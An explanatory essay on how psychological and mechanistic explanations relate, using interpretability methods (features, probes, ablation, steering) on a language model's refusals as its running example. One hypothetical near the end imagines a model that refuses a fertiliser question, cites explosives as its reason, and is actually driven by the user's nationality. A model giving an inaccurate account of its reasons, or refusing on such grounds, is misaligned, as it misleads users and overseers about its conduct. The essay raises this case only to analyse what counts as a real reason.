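# Psychological and Mechanistic Explanations of Behaviour, and When Interpretability Findings Explain

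## What is the difference between explaining an agent and explaining its parts?

A psychological explanation accounts for what an agent does in terms of its beliefs, desires, intentions or character. A mechanistic explanation does so in terms of the agent's parts, what each part does and how they are organised. Philosophers of psychology have argued for decades about how the two fit together when both concern the same behaviour. For most of that time the agents were people and animals, whose internal workings are hard to study directly. The debate now also covers language models, whose internal states interpretability researchers can record in full and alter at will to see what happens.

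A woman rests her hand on a hot stove plate, feels pain and takes her hand away. If asked why she moved it, she will say that it hurt. A physiologist would answer that heat activates certain sensory nerves in the skin, which send a signal up the arm to the spinal cord. Some cells there relay the signal to the brain, while others connect within the cord to the motor nerves that bend the arm. The short pathway through the cord can jerk the hand away before she feels anything, so "because it hurt" would be the wrong explanation of the first twitch. The example here concerns the slower movement, which she makes after feeling the pain.

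Suppose a user asks a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for instructions for making a nerve agent, and it refuses. The everyday explanation is that the model took the request to be harmful. People explain its behaviour this way even though it is disputed whether language models literally take anything to be the case. The mechanistic explanation describes the numbers that the program computed between receiving the request and producing the first word of its answer.

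### What an explanation has to do

Each of these explanations answers a why-question. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, asks for something more in *Making Things Happen* (2003): an explanation should let us say what would have happened had things been different. On his account, X helps to explain Y only if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because pushing the needle back up by hand wouldn't stop the storm. Y need not respond to every change in X, however. Pressing the accelerator explains a car's speed even though, past some point, pressing harder does nothing.

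On this account, X need not be small or physical. Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, gives the example of a passenger who boards a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. We may well know, without knowing anything about her brain, that she would have boarded a different bus had she thought differently.

The stove example is similar, except that the two explanations help predict different things. The nerve pathways let us predict what a local anaesthetic would do, while knowing that the woman moved because it hurt, and that she likes money, lets us make a fair guess at whether she would keep still for a thousand dollars. Predicting that from the nerve pathways would be much harder, if it is possible at all.

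### Coarse and fine descriptions

Writers on this subject often conflate three distinctions. One, usually called *molar* versus *molecular*, is about level of detail. "Molar" comes from the Latin for a mass, as opposed to its particles. The psychologist Edward Tolman brought the word into the study of behaviour. He credited it to the philosopher C. D. Broad, who in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925) had separated a behaviourism about gross, observable activity from one about supposed processes among the molecules of the brain.

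Rafael (2020) recounts in *Behaviorismo Molar* that the first chapter of Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* (1932) presents behaviour as a molar phenomenon, in opposition to John Watson, the founder of behaviourism. Watson treated complex behaviour as a sum of simple connections between stimulus and response, and described both in more or less physical and physiological terms. He saw even a social situation as a large bundle of stimuli. Tolman would say that the woman at the stove takes her hand off the plate, whereas a molecular account would list her muscle contractions.

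"Molar" has since acquired another sense. William Baum, a contemporary behaviour analyst whom Rafael compares with Tolman, uses it for a view that relates behaviour to its consequences over long stretches of time, instead of pairing each response with whatever immediately follows it. The older sense is the relevant one for agents and their parts. In that sense, a molar explanation explains the behaviour of a whole system by states or dispositions of the whole system.

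A molar explanation need not refer to a mind. "She pulls away from anything hotter than fifty degrees" describes a disposition of the whole woman without reference to what she feels or wants. A psychological explanation is a molar explanation that uses terms such as belief, desire, intention or character trait. The two are easy to confuse because Tolman himself combined them. Ormrod (2008) notes that, unlike his behaviourist contemporaries, he included internal mental phenomena in his explanations of learning.

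### Persons and their parts

A different distinction is between describing a person and describing the person's parts. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind, introduced it in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using pain as his example. Once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows where it hurts, and that this made her react, we have said everything that the vocabulary of persons allows. She can simply tell where it hurts, without doing anything further in order to tell. To explain more, we have to stop talking about people, their sensations and their activities, and turn to what Dennett called "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system".

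Dennett did not strictly define "personal" and "sub-personal", and later writers have applied the terms to states, processes, facts and much else. *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (Dänzer, 2023) clarifies the distinction by applying it first to statements. A statement is at the personal level if it is transparently about a person's mental events or intentional actions, and at the sub-personal level if it is transparently about the person's parts or internal organisation. An explanation takes its level from the statements in it, so an explanation that contains both kinds is mixed.

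Dänzer's examples show that a sentence's grammatical subject is a poor guide to whether the sentence is personal or sub-personal. "Paul is in such-and-such a neural state" is sub-personal even though its subject is a person, and "The upcoming exam was at the forefront of Paul's mind" is personal even though its subject is an exam. The word "transparently" is there because of functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever internal state plays a certain causal role. Some functionalists hold that "Paul believes that snow is white" is, on analysis, a claim about Paul's internal organisation. They may be right, but one can understand the sentence without thinking so, and so it is still at the personal level.

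Dänzer's definition classifies "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" as sub-personal, which sounds odd. Dänzer accepts this because any rule for excluding calf muscles would probably exclude some nerve tissue too, and it does seem a small drawback. The definition's advantage is that people can use it whatever their view of how the levels relate, whereas Hornsby builds a claim about that relation into the distinction.

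Hornsby also gives an example that separates the personal/sub-personal distinction from the molar/molecular one, which is about grain. A mass of gas has a pressure, a volume and a temperature, and its molecules have velocities. The molar/molecular distinction applies here because there is a coarse description of the whole and a fine description of its parts. But neither description includes a person, and it would be as silly to credit the gas with reasons as to credit a molecule with them, so the personal/sub-personal distinction does not apply.

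Whether "personal" applies to a language model depends on how the word is used. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes how some philosophers reserve "person" for a rational, reflective agent who can answer for what she does, which excludes infants, animals and artificial systems. Most cognitive scientists, according to the entry, mean only an individual or a cognitive system, and will ascribe linguistic competence to an AI or personality traits to a rat. In that weaker sense, "the model took the request to be harmful" is a personal-level statement because it ascribes a state to the whole system, whatever that turns out to be for a language model.

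### Explaining by beliefs and explaining by machinery

Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, contrasts two kinds of explanation. The first explains an event by the events before it, as when we say that a window broke because someone threw a stone at it. The second explains a feature of a thing by what the thing consists of, as when we use the molecular structure of the glass to explain why it shattered in that particular way. Everyday psychology mostly gives the first kind, explaining what people do by the propositional attitudes that led up to it. Propositional attitudes are states, such as beliefs and desires, that are directed at propositions: the belief *that the plate is hot*, the hope *that it will cool*. Mechanistic explanation is of the second kind. It explains a phenomenon by the parts that produce it, which are called the components of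 the mechanism for that phenomenon.

Drayson says that Dennett's distinction between persons and their parts does not line up with the one between psychological and mechanistic explanation, because psychologists often describe the parts in mental terms too. The standard illustration is the model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974. It breaks down a person's ability to follow directions, or to do sums in her head, into the work of three subsystems. One stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, one handles visual and spatial information, and a "central executive" coordinates them and discriminates relevant information from irrelevant. Drayson calls such explanations psychological because rehearsing and discriminating are things that people do. If a psychological explanation has to concern the whole agent, as in the narrower usage, then the Baddeley–Hitch model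 is a mechanistic explanation whose components are described in psychological words.

Critics used to object that such models explain intelligence by positing little intelligent creatures inside the head. Drayson replies, with a point she traces to the psychologist Fred Attneave, that this is acceptable as long as each creature is less intelligent than the whole it helps to explain. Theorists can then break each creature down into still less intelligent ones, until they reach operations so simple that describing them requires no mental terms.

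An explanation can also be sub-personal without being mechanistic. "Her arm bent because a motor nerve fired" is sub-personal, but it cites one earlier event and describes no mechanism. Dänzer complains that theories of how hearers work out what a speaker meant often do the same, explaining one sub-personal process by an earlier one.

An explanation by parts can also be coarse-grained. One of Drayson's examples of a system that we understand through its parts is a cow's digestive system, whose main parts are stomach chambers. The chambers are fine-grained compared with the cow and coarse-grained compared with a cell, but explaining digestion by what each chamber does is mechanistic either way.

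### The intentional stance

A couple of years after *Content and Consciousness*, Dennett proposed a way to think about when psychological explanation is appropriate. We can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics (the physical stance), or from what its designer built it to do, assuming it works (the design stance). We can also treat it as a rational agent (the intentional stance). We then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants given those beliefs. A person playing against a chess program takes the intentional stance without thinking. She assumes that the program wants to save its queen and sees the threat from the bishop, so she expects it to move the queen, and she can do this without knowing any of the code. We can take the same stance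 toward a thermostat, but talking about what it believes adds nothing to knowing how it works. Dennett's test is whether the stance predicts successfully, and critics have long objected that a thing might pass this test with no inner life at all.

### What there is to look at inside a language model

A language model computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are words and fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a typical layer, an operation called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector for "bank" can depend on whether "river" came earlier. Another operation transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*ᵢ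 and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so a forty-word refusal takes at least forty runs.

A language model's response depends on two sets of numbers, its weights and its activations. The weights determine how each layer transforms its input. Training sets them, first by having the model predict a huge body of text and then by using examples or ratings of good answers, including refusals of dangerous requests. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same from one request to the next. The activations are the values that the network's units take while it processes a particular input, so they differ between a request for a nerve agent and a request for a pancake recipe. Researchers who look inside a model to find out why it refused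 a request mostly study its activations.

Single units are often hard to interpret because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they take to represent something. Let *h* be the vector of activations at some layer, and let *v* be a unit vector. The product *h*·*v* measures how far the activations lie along *v*. If it is large for requests about poisons and bombs and small for requests about pancakes, a researcher may label *v* "harmful request", though this label is a hypothesis. A circuit is a set of connected features or units that researchers think carry out a computation together. For example, a feature for dangerous chemicals and a feature for how-to questions might both feed the "harmful request" feature, which then raises the score of the tokens that begin a refusal.

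A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. The researcher collects activations *h* from requests that people have sorted into harmful and harmless, then fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*h* + *b*))) is near one for the harmful requests and near zero for the rest. If the probe also sorts new requests correctly, the activations carry information about harmfulness. The probe alone doesn't show whether the model uses that information, because it reads the activations without changing the model's computation.

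Ablation and steering change the computation. Ablating a feature means removing it, for example by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, or holding it at a fixed value such as its average over many inputs. Steering adds the feature by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v* for some chosen strength α. The researcher then checks whether the model still refuses the nerve agent request after ablation, or starts refusing the pancake request after steering. Both methods are attempts at interventions in Woodward's sense, but they can fall short of his standard because a large change along *v* may disturb other things in the network that also affect the answer.

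Dennett's distinction applies to the results. "The model took the request to be harmful" describes the whole model, while "This direction in the twentieth layer stands for harmfulness" describes a part of it. The two statements may describe different facts, though it is easy to infer one from the other because both involve harmfulness.

This raises three questions. The first, which philosophers call the interface problem, is how explaining an act by beliefs or intentions relates to explaining the same act by parts. The second is whether an investigator must describe the parts by what they contribute to the behaviour of the whole, or can divide up the system in some other way. The third is what a finding about a feature inside a network must show before it explains anything the model does.

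## Do psychological and mechanistic explanations compete, or answer different questions?

Suppose one engineer says a language model refused a request because it took the request to be harmful, and another says it refused because its activations lay far along a certain direction in the twentieth layer. They may be disagreeing, or they may both be right and be answering different questions. The interface problem is to say how the two explanations are related. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes it from the mind–body problem, which asks whether minds are physical. Someone can be certain that minds are physical and still not know what the facts about nerve cells add to an explanation like "because it hurt".

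In a 2005 textbook on the philosophy of psychology, José Bermúdez sorted the answers into three groups. Autonomists think that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires don't depend on what we learn about a system's parts. Functionalists think that the system's abilities break down into simpler abilities of its parts. On the co-evolutionary view, findings about the parts may change the psychological terms. Other philosophers now deny that there is a personal level, or argue that where it begins depends on us.

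### Showing that an action made sense

The best-known autonomists are Donald Davidson, John McDowell and Hornsby. Jurjako (2024), in *Are mental dysfunctions autonomous from brain dysfunctions?*, sets out their argument but rejects its conclusion. To find out what someone believes and wants, we look for beliefs and desires that fit together and would lead her to act as she does. If Hornsby's passenger wants to go to Westminster, thinks that this bus goes there and has no reason to wait, we expect her to board. If she walks away, we suspect that we were wrong about what she wanted or thought. An explanation that cites her beliefs and desires therefore shows that boarding made sense, given how she saw things. Standards of reasonableness don't apply to her nerve cells, which fire or don't depending on their inputs. Autonomists conclude that no description of her nerves, however complete, could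 show that boarding made sense.

Wilkinson (2014), in *Levels and kinds of explanation*, imagines a man who holds up a mushroom, says that it is deadly and that he does not intend to kill himself, and then eats it. We would not have predicted this, and we would not understand why he did it. Perhaps he was lying, or demonstrating an antidote. An account of the nerve signals that moved his jaw would not help us understand why he ate it. Similarly, someone who asks a friend why he thought James was at home wants to hear that he saw James's car in the driveway. If he described the light striking his retina, she would think he was joking.

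Philosophers who accept this contrast disagree about whether reasons are causes. Davidson thought they are, and Hornsby argues that we can recognise mental causation only when we are talking about persons. Wilkinson would rather not call reasons causes, but thinks little depends on it. Even if wanting to ask a question causes someone to raise her hand, we may mention that desire because it shows the point of doing so.

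The main objection to autonomism is that it protects everyday psychology from evidence. If no finding about the parts could bear on why someone believed something, we could go on giving the same reasons for her belief whatever neuroscientists discovered. Wilkinson describes a case in which such findings clearly do bear on a belief. People with the Capgras delusion insist that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone they love. People with another condition, prosopagnosia, cannot say whose face they are looking at, but some still show a bodily response to familiar faces, measurable as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. The psychologists Ellis and Young suggested that the Capgras delusion is the reverse, in that people with it recognise the face but lack the emotional response. Later measurements found that people with the delusion had a reduced skin response to familiar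 faces.

This suggests that the patient's reason for thinking the woman is not his mother is that she feels unfamiliar to him. It would have been hard to find that explanation by asking what a reasonable person would conclude from seeing his mother. But the measurements don't establish it. Some philosophers hold that the damage produces the belief directly, and that the mother feels unfamiliar because the patient already thinks she is an impostor. If so, he has no grounds for the belief, and we can't answer "Why does he believe it?" by giving any. We could still explain his actions toward her by saying that he took her for an impostor.

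An autonomist can accept all this by saying that findings about the parts help us discover someone's reasons, or discover that there are none, without being reasons themselves. But the case does rule out any form of autonomism on which those findings never matter. *Constitutive relevance and the personal/subpersonal distinction* goes further and argues, with addiction as its main example, that some sub-personal facts are part of what a personal-level phenomenon is, rather than merely making it possible.

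For an autonomist, then, the finding about the twentieth layer cannot replace the explanation "it took the request to be harmful". The finding might explain how the network produced the words of a refusal, but it does not show what reasons there were to refuse. It could still show that the psychological explanation is false. Suppose the direction responded to the word "nerve", and the model refused questions about trapped nerves just as readily. The harmfulness of the request would then have played no part in the refusal. The autonomist's argument also applies only to things that act for reasons. If language models do not, there are no reasons for the mechanistic explanation to leave out.

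### Breaking an ability into simpler ones

Functionalists start from models like Baddeley and Hitch's account of working memory, whose subsystems psychologists can break down further. For instance, the subsystem for speech-like sounds has one part that stores them and another that rehearses them.

Drayson, who reads Dennett as a functionalist, thinks that everyday explanations and explanations that break an ability down into its parts explain different things. A woman's beliefs and desires explain why she added up the restaurant bill, while the breakdown explains how she is able to add. Neither explanation has to displace the other, although there is a further argument about whether a complete account of the parts would leave her beliefs no role in producing her behaviour.

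Some functionalists make a stronger claim. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a certain computational relation to an internal representation of it. On his view, when a person reasons from one thought to another, her brain turns one set of internal symbols into another. If Fodor was right, psychological and mechanistic explanations refer to the same states in different words, so they could hardly compete. Drayson stresses that this is an additional claim about what beliefs are. Psychologists can break abilities down without accepting it or supposing that every belief has its own internal counterpart.

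Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, object to the psychological words that functionalists use for the parts. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) they argue that only a whole living animal can see, believe or decide. They call it the mereological fallacy to say that the animal's brain does these things, because this applies to a part a word that makes sense only when applied to the whole. They think that "the brain decided" and "the brain did not decide" are equally senseless, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a goalkeeper's left foot won or lost the match. Making the little creatures in the head progressively simpler does not answer this objection, because it concerns what the words mean, not how much intelligence they presuppose.

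Bennett and Hacker were following Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that we can say only of a human being, and of what behaves like one, that it sees or is blind, is conscious or unconscious. Dennett's reply, which Drayson quotes, relies on Wittgenstein's inclusion of things that behave like a human being. He says that parts of our brains do things that are "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", and that the likeness is close enough to justify extending those words to them.

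Jurjako suggests how to tell when it is close enough. Economists built mathematical models of how a rational agent makes decisions under uncertainty, and neuroscientists found that the same models predict how the brain handles perceptual information and produces motor signals. That is some reason to describe the brain in the models' terms. But a model of flowing liquid may predict traffic jams even though traffic isn't a liquid, so we also need an independent reason to expect the two things to be alike. Jurjako's reason is that the brain gives us the mind's abilities, and evolution shaped the brain and those abilities together.

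This seems enough to reject a general ban on using psychological words for parts, but each use still has to be justified separately. The words may also lose some of their meaning when applied to parts. Neuroscientists who say that the brain has a "belief" often mean only that one of its states encodes a probability distribution, and nobody would infer from this that the person would assert anything.

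Functionalists can therefore accept that a feature helps to explain a refusal if it does some simpler job, such as picking out the names of poisons, that contributes to the model's ability to refuse harmful requests. (This leaves open whether investigators *have* to identify parts by their contributions.) A feature that "decides whether to refuse" would explain very little, because the decision is what we wanted to explain.

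We also cannot infer that a whole system believes something from the fact that one of its parts represents it. Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, gives the example of shading. The human visual system works out the shapes of things as if light always came from above, so it takes a bump lit from below for a hollow lit from above. Most people also believe that light usually comes from above, but that belief is separate from the visual system's assumption. In some illusions, the visual system keeps interpreting a scene in a way that conflicts with what the viewer believes about it. The philosopher Stephen Stich called such states *subdoxastic*, meaning that they carry information the person cannot report or use in her wider reasoning. A "harmful request" feature might be similar, triggering refusals but having no effect on what the model says when someone asks whether the request was harmful.

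### Changing the psychological words

Dennett also thought that learning about the parts could give us reason to replace a psychological word. In *Content and Consciousness* he divided "aware" into two terms. A person is aware₁ of something if it reaches the part of her that produces speech, so that she can report it. She is aware₂ of it if it guides what she is doing, whether or not she can report it. Someone who steers round a bend while deep in conversation is aware₂ of the bend and may not be aware₁ of it. Both terms describe the whole person, but what happens in her parts determines which apply. *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, quotes Dennett as saying he meant the terms to "bridge the gap between the personal and the subpersonal".

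The best argument for this approach is that people started using words like "aware" without knowing how the underlying mechanisms work. If one word covers two states that can occur separately, explanations that use it will sometimes mislead. Suppose researchers found that one feature in a language model controlled whether it refused a request, and another controlled whether it described the request as harmful. The question "Did the model take the request to be harmful?" might then have no single answer, and it would be sensible to split it in two. On the co-evolutionary view, a finding about a feature can change the psychological explanation as well as add a mechanistic one.

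Such revision has limits. *A plea for a more dialectical relationship between personal and subpersonal levels* asks whether we could tell that a sub-personal state deserves to be called mental without relying on the concepts of everyday psychology. If we couldn't, it would be hard to replace those concepts all at once, because we would need them to recognise the states meant to replace them. Dennett's terms avoid this difficulty because he began with the ordinary word and kept the person as the one who is aware. But they may not answer the question someone is asking. A judge who asks whether a driver was aware of the cyclist may be trying to decide whether to blame the driver, and "aware₂ but not aware₁" doesn't settle that.

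### Doing without a personal level

Rupert claims in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level* that there is no personal level. He does not deny that people have beliefs and conscious experiences, but he argues that scientists' best explanations of intelligent behaviour mix such states with others that nobody can detect by introspection, and that sorting the states into two levels does not improve the explanations. Solids and gases also have different causal properties, he points out, but we do not conclude that nature has a solid level and a gaseous level.

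In *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, a revised talk from 2018, Rupert argues against a view of cognitive science that he finds in McDowell, Hornsby and many others. They hold that introspection and common sense tell us what persons do, and that scientists then look for the mechanisms that make those things possible. Tyler Burge, for example, writes that vision science assumes that people sometimes see things more or less accurately, and tries to explain how. Rupert replies that vision scientists are trying to account for data, such as people's reports of an object's shape or orientation. In his view, if people turn out to see mostly accurately, that will be a result of the research and not a starting point.

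Rupert adds that he has found no case in which cognitive scientists rejected an otherwise better model because it conflicted with what philosophers claimed to know about persons. This is modest evidence from one critic, and his opponents could answer it by producing a case. He also mocks what he calls the "argument from the italicized pronoun", in which a philosopher insists that *I* see the tree and my visual cortex doesn't. A whole often has properties that its parts lack, such as the height of a person's body, but this does not create a new level of reality.

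Wilkinson's thought experiment about inserted thoughts is a good test of this view. Some people with schizophrenia deny that certain of their thoughts are their own. Suppose neuroscientists could predict from a brain scan exactly when a patient would deny that a thought was hers. Wilkinson thinks they might still not know on what grounds she denied it, or whether she had any, and that this would be a real gap in their knowledge. Rupert could answer that if a strange experience leads her to disown the thought, a good enough account of what produces her reports will include that experience. They would then disagree only about whether asking for her grounds means asking for more than which of her states led to which.

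If Rupert is right, the two engineers do not need a theory of how their levels connect. A single account of the refusal could include both "It took the request to be harmful" and "its activations lay along this direction" if each helps predict what happens when researchers change the request or the activations.

Westfall wants to keep the distinction, since a good deal of philosophy depends on it, but thinks it surprisingly hard to say what personal states have in common. Beliefs, pains, moods, skills and character traits all belong to persons. Consciousness can't be what they share, because a character trait need not be conscious. Philosophers might manage to specify a causal role for each of these states, but a list of roles wouldn't explain what makes them all personal.

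Westfall's solution is that *we* determine what goes on the list. A state is personal if it is of a kind recognised by folk psychology, our everyday ability to predict, explain and influence one another. Westfall compares this to being a senior citizen. A man is a senior citizen because he is over sixty-five, but being over sixty-five makes him one only because people accept that threshold. For mental states, how human psychology works, rather than agreement, settles which ones count as personal. If some culture did not explain behaviour by beliefs at all, what counts as personal might be partly relative to culture, which Westfall is prepared to accept.

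Westfall's proposal distinguishes personal states from other states, but it doesn't settle how explanations that cite the two kinds are related. For interpretability research, it implies that labelling a direction "harmful request" does not make an explanation that cites it psychological. The direction would have to correspond to the state people have in mind when they say that someone took a request to be harmful, and we expect that state to affect both what she says about the request and whether she complies.

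### Whether these answers are rivals

Drayson doubts that autonomists and functionalists disagree about the same thing. Functionalists distinguish psychological descriptions of a whole person from those of the person's parts. Drayson thinks autonomists are instead using the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the "space of reasons", where we justify what we think and do, and the "space of causes". In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, she describes McDowell and others of the "Pittsburgh school" as having tried to map Dennett's distinction onto Sellars's. If she is right, autonomism doesn't answer the interface problem.

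*Personal and Subpersonal Explanation* disputes this by finding three different answers in Dennett's 1969 book. About pain he was an autonomist. He wrote that when we turn to the nerves, "we abandon the subject matter of pains as well". About reasons he was closer to a functionalist. He held that a reason is a person's real reason for acting because one of the information-processing events that cause her action has that reason as its content. His third answer was to revise the word "aware". The abstract concludes that autonomists and functionalists do share a distinction but give competing accounts of how its two sides relate, and that more than one of these accounts may be legitimate.

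The passages show that Dennett's distinction did not commit him to one account of the relation, but not that he was right each time. Dänzer's definition, which is neutral about the relation, supports the abstract's case. Drayson herself says that autonomy does not follow from the distinction alone, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to count autonomism as an answer to the same question.

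Autonomism and functionalism conflict only when they concern the same thing, so autonomism about pain is compatible with functionalism about reasons. Suppose a language model refuses a question about fertiliser and says that it did so because fertiliser can be made into explosives. Researchers then find that the user's nationality contributed to the refusal and that nothing to do with explosives did. On Dennett's account of reasons, the danger of explosives was not the model's real reason, if it has reasons at all. An autonomist who thinks that only the model's words and actions could settle what its reason was would have to disagree.

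Another possibility is that the explanation we need depends on what we want to know. Jurjako and Wilkinson (2025) offer a pragmatist proposal about the distinction, and Wilkinson defended a pragmatic view of explanation in 2014. On that view, an explanation is a good answer to a question someone is asking, so two explanations compete directly only when they answer the same question. The asker's interests determine what counts as an answer, but not whether it is true.

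Even when two questions are different, the answer to one can show that the other rests on a false assumption. Asking who was to blame for a plane crash assumes that somebody could have prevented it, and the facts about the weather may show that nobody could. Similarly, an engineer who wants a language model to stop refusing harmless requests needs to know what to change inside it, while a user whose request it refused may want to know what was wrong with the request. A finding about a feature could give the engineer everything she needs without answering the user's question, but it could also show that nothing was wrong with the request.

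## Would a complete account of the parts make the psychological explanation redundant?

Engineers can use all the activations at a language model's twentieth layer and the weights of its later layers to calculate how likely it is to begin a refusal, without ever considering whether the model took the request to be harmful. What could the psychological explanation add, then, apart from saving time?

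### Kim's exclusion argument

The best-known argument that psychological explanations of people are redundant is the *exclusion argument*, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed from the late 1980s. Kim was arguing against the common view that the mind depends entirely on the brain but isn't identical to it. On this view, when the woman moves her hand off the stove plate because it hurts, a state of her nerve cells *realises* her pain, which means that being in pain amounts, in her case, to being in that state. But the pain and the nerve state are still distinct, because an octopus could be in pain with very different nerves.

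Kim adds two premises, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) labels Completeness and No Overdetermination. Completeness is the claim that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause. The movement of the woman's arm is a physical effect, so it had a sufficient physical cause, which we can assume was the nerve state. A common defence of Completeness is that physicists have been very successful at finding the causes of physical events without ever having to include anything irreducibly mental among them.

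No Overdetermination is the claim that physical effects do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own. Two assassins may happen to shoot the same man at the same moment, but it would be a strange coincidence if every arm movement had two such causes.

If the nerve state was sufficient and the pain was something else, then counting the pain as a cause too would seem to give every such movement two sufficient causes, like a death in which two assassins each fire a fatal shot. So the pain did not cause the movement. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's question: if every physical event has a physical cause, "how is a mental cause also possible?" According to *Review of Kim*, he thought that materialists must either identify mental states with physical states or accept that mental states cause nothing and therefore, in his view, do not exist.

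This would be worse than redundancy. If "because it hurt" names a cause that wasn't one, the explanation is false.

Completeness is easy to accept for a language model, since anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation. But Kim's argument then also applies to the states that interpretability researchers study. The same network can run on different makes of chip, so different patterns of voltage can realise the same activations. If the cause is always whatever realises a state, and not the state itself, then activations cause nothing, and neither do features or circuits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument threatens every property that different physical states can realise, including those that biologists and geologists study. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed, while others reply that we aren't entitled to assume that geological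 properties are causes. Either way, nobody can use Kim's argument to reject beliefs as causes and still keep features.

The comparison with two assassins seems to be the weak point. Either assassin could have fired without the other, but the woman's nerve state could not have occurred without her pain if it realises that pain. In the encyclopedia's example, Gus steps on Lilian's toe. Gus and his foot both cause her discomfort, and we don't have to choose between them or treat them as independent causes. Some philosophers therefore hold that the causal powers of a mental state are included among those of the physical state that realises it. This removes the conflict, but it gives us no reason to mention the pain when we could mention the nerve state.

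### Detail that makes no difference

Hilary Putnam gave a reason to think it would not in *Philosophy and Our Mental Life* (1975), using the example of a peg and a board. The peg is a cube with sides of fifteen-sixteenths of an inch, and the board has a square hole one inch across and a round hole one inch in diameter. The peg goes through the square hole but not the round one, because both objects are rigid and each face of the peg measures about 1.33 inches diagonally. In principle, we could also calculate this from the positions and velocities of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought that such a calculation would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would bury the few relevant facts among countless irrelevant ones.

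Jerry Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) adds that a kind of thing recognised in psychology or economics may have no single physical counterpart. People have paid with strings of shells, banknotes and cheques. Economists can generalise about all these payments, but a physical description of them would be a long list of things with nothing interesting in common. If beliefs are like money in this way, replacing each belief with a list of its physical realisers would lose the psychological generalisations.

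Kim also answered this by suggesting that "pain" may cover several kinds of state, such as pain-for-humans and pain-for-octopuses, each identical with its own physical state. In 1992 he compared such cases to jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Whether we should divide pain this way seems to depend on how similarly its realisers behave, which we can't infer merely from there being many of them.

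In the same year, Stephen Yablo proposed a test for whether a description of a cause contains the right amount of detail. A pigeon named Sophie has learnt to peck at red targets and no others, and she pecks when shown a scarlet one. The target's being scarlet was sufficient, but "scarlet" is too specific, since she would also have pecked at crimson. "Coloured" is too general, since she would have ignored blue. "Red" avoids both faults, so Yablo calls the target's being red *proportional* to her pecking. More exactly, a property C is proportional to an effect E if E would not have happened had some more general version of C been present without C, and would still have happened had C been present without any given more specific version of it.

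Yablo thought that a mental state is related to its physical realiser much as red is to scarlet, which would often make the mental state the better candidate for the cause. Critics dispute the comparison. Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with citing scarlet as the cause. According to the Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo claims it is false that the scarlet colour caused the peck. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, accepts that scarlet caused the peck but considers the statement uninformative, since it leaves out that other shades of red would have caused it too.

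Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that a preference for proportional causes can lead to explanations so general that they are almost empty. Sophie might also peck if someone tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum. The description that best covers the conditions for pecking would then be "the target was red, or someone tickled her or stimulated her cerebellum", which barely explains why she pecked this time.

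Woodward replies that colour, tickling and stimulation are separate variables. An experimenter can change one without changing the others, or blindfold Sophie so that colour has no effect but tickling still does. Combining them into one yes-or-no variable loses this information, so the combined explanation does worse by the standard that was supposed to favour it. Similarly, "something about the request triggered a refusal" fits every request that a language model refuses, but gives no information about how one refusal differs from another.

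### Holding the psychological state fixed

Woodward's main proposal is a condition he calls *conditional irrelevance*. Let H be a high-level variable, L a more detailed low-level variable, and E the effect to be explained. Suppose some changes to H make a difference to E, and so do some changes to L. L is still irrelevant to E, conditional on H, if changing L makes no difference to E when H is held fixed and the changes to L are compatible with H's value.

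The condition is easy to write down for a system that involves no chance. Let *h*(*l*) be the value of H that goes with the low-level state *l*, and let *f*(*l*) be the effect that follows when an experimenter puts the system into *l*. The requirement is that

if *h*(*l*) = *h*(*l*′), then *f*(*l*) = *f*(*l*′).

If so, there is a function *g* such that *f*(*l*) = *g*(*h*(*l*)) for every *l*, and someone who knows only H can predict E as well as someone who knows L. For Sophie, *l* is the exact shade, *h*(*l*) is whether that shade is red, and *f*(*l*) is whether she pecks.

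Woodward's condition is stronger than Fodor's point about many realisers, because it requires all the realisers of a high-level state to have the same effect, whereas two low-level states are enough to show that a high-level state has more than one realiser. Gases come close to meeting the condition. The molecules in a gas could have countless different positions and velocities at the same temperature, pressure and volume, and almost all of these arrangements lead to the same large-scale behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses an idea related to Woodward's condition, causal abstraction, on which a simpler causal model predicts the results of interventions on a more detailed one.

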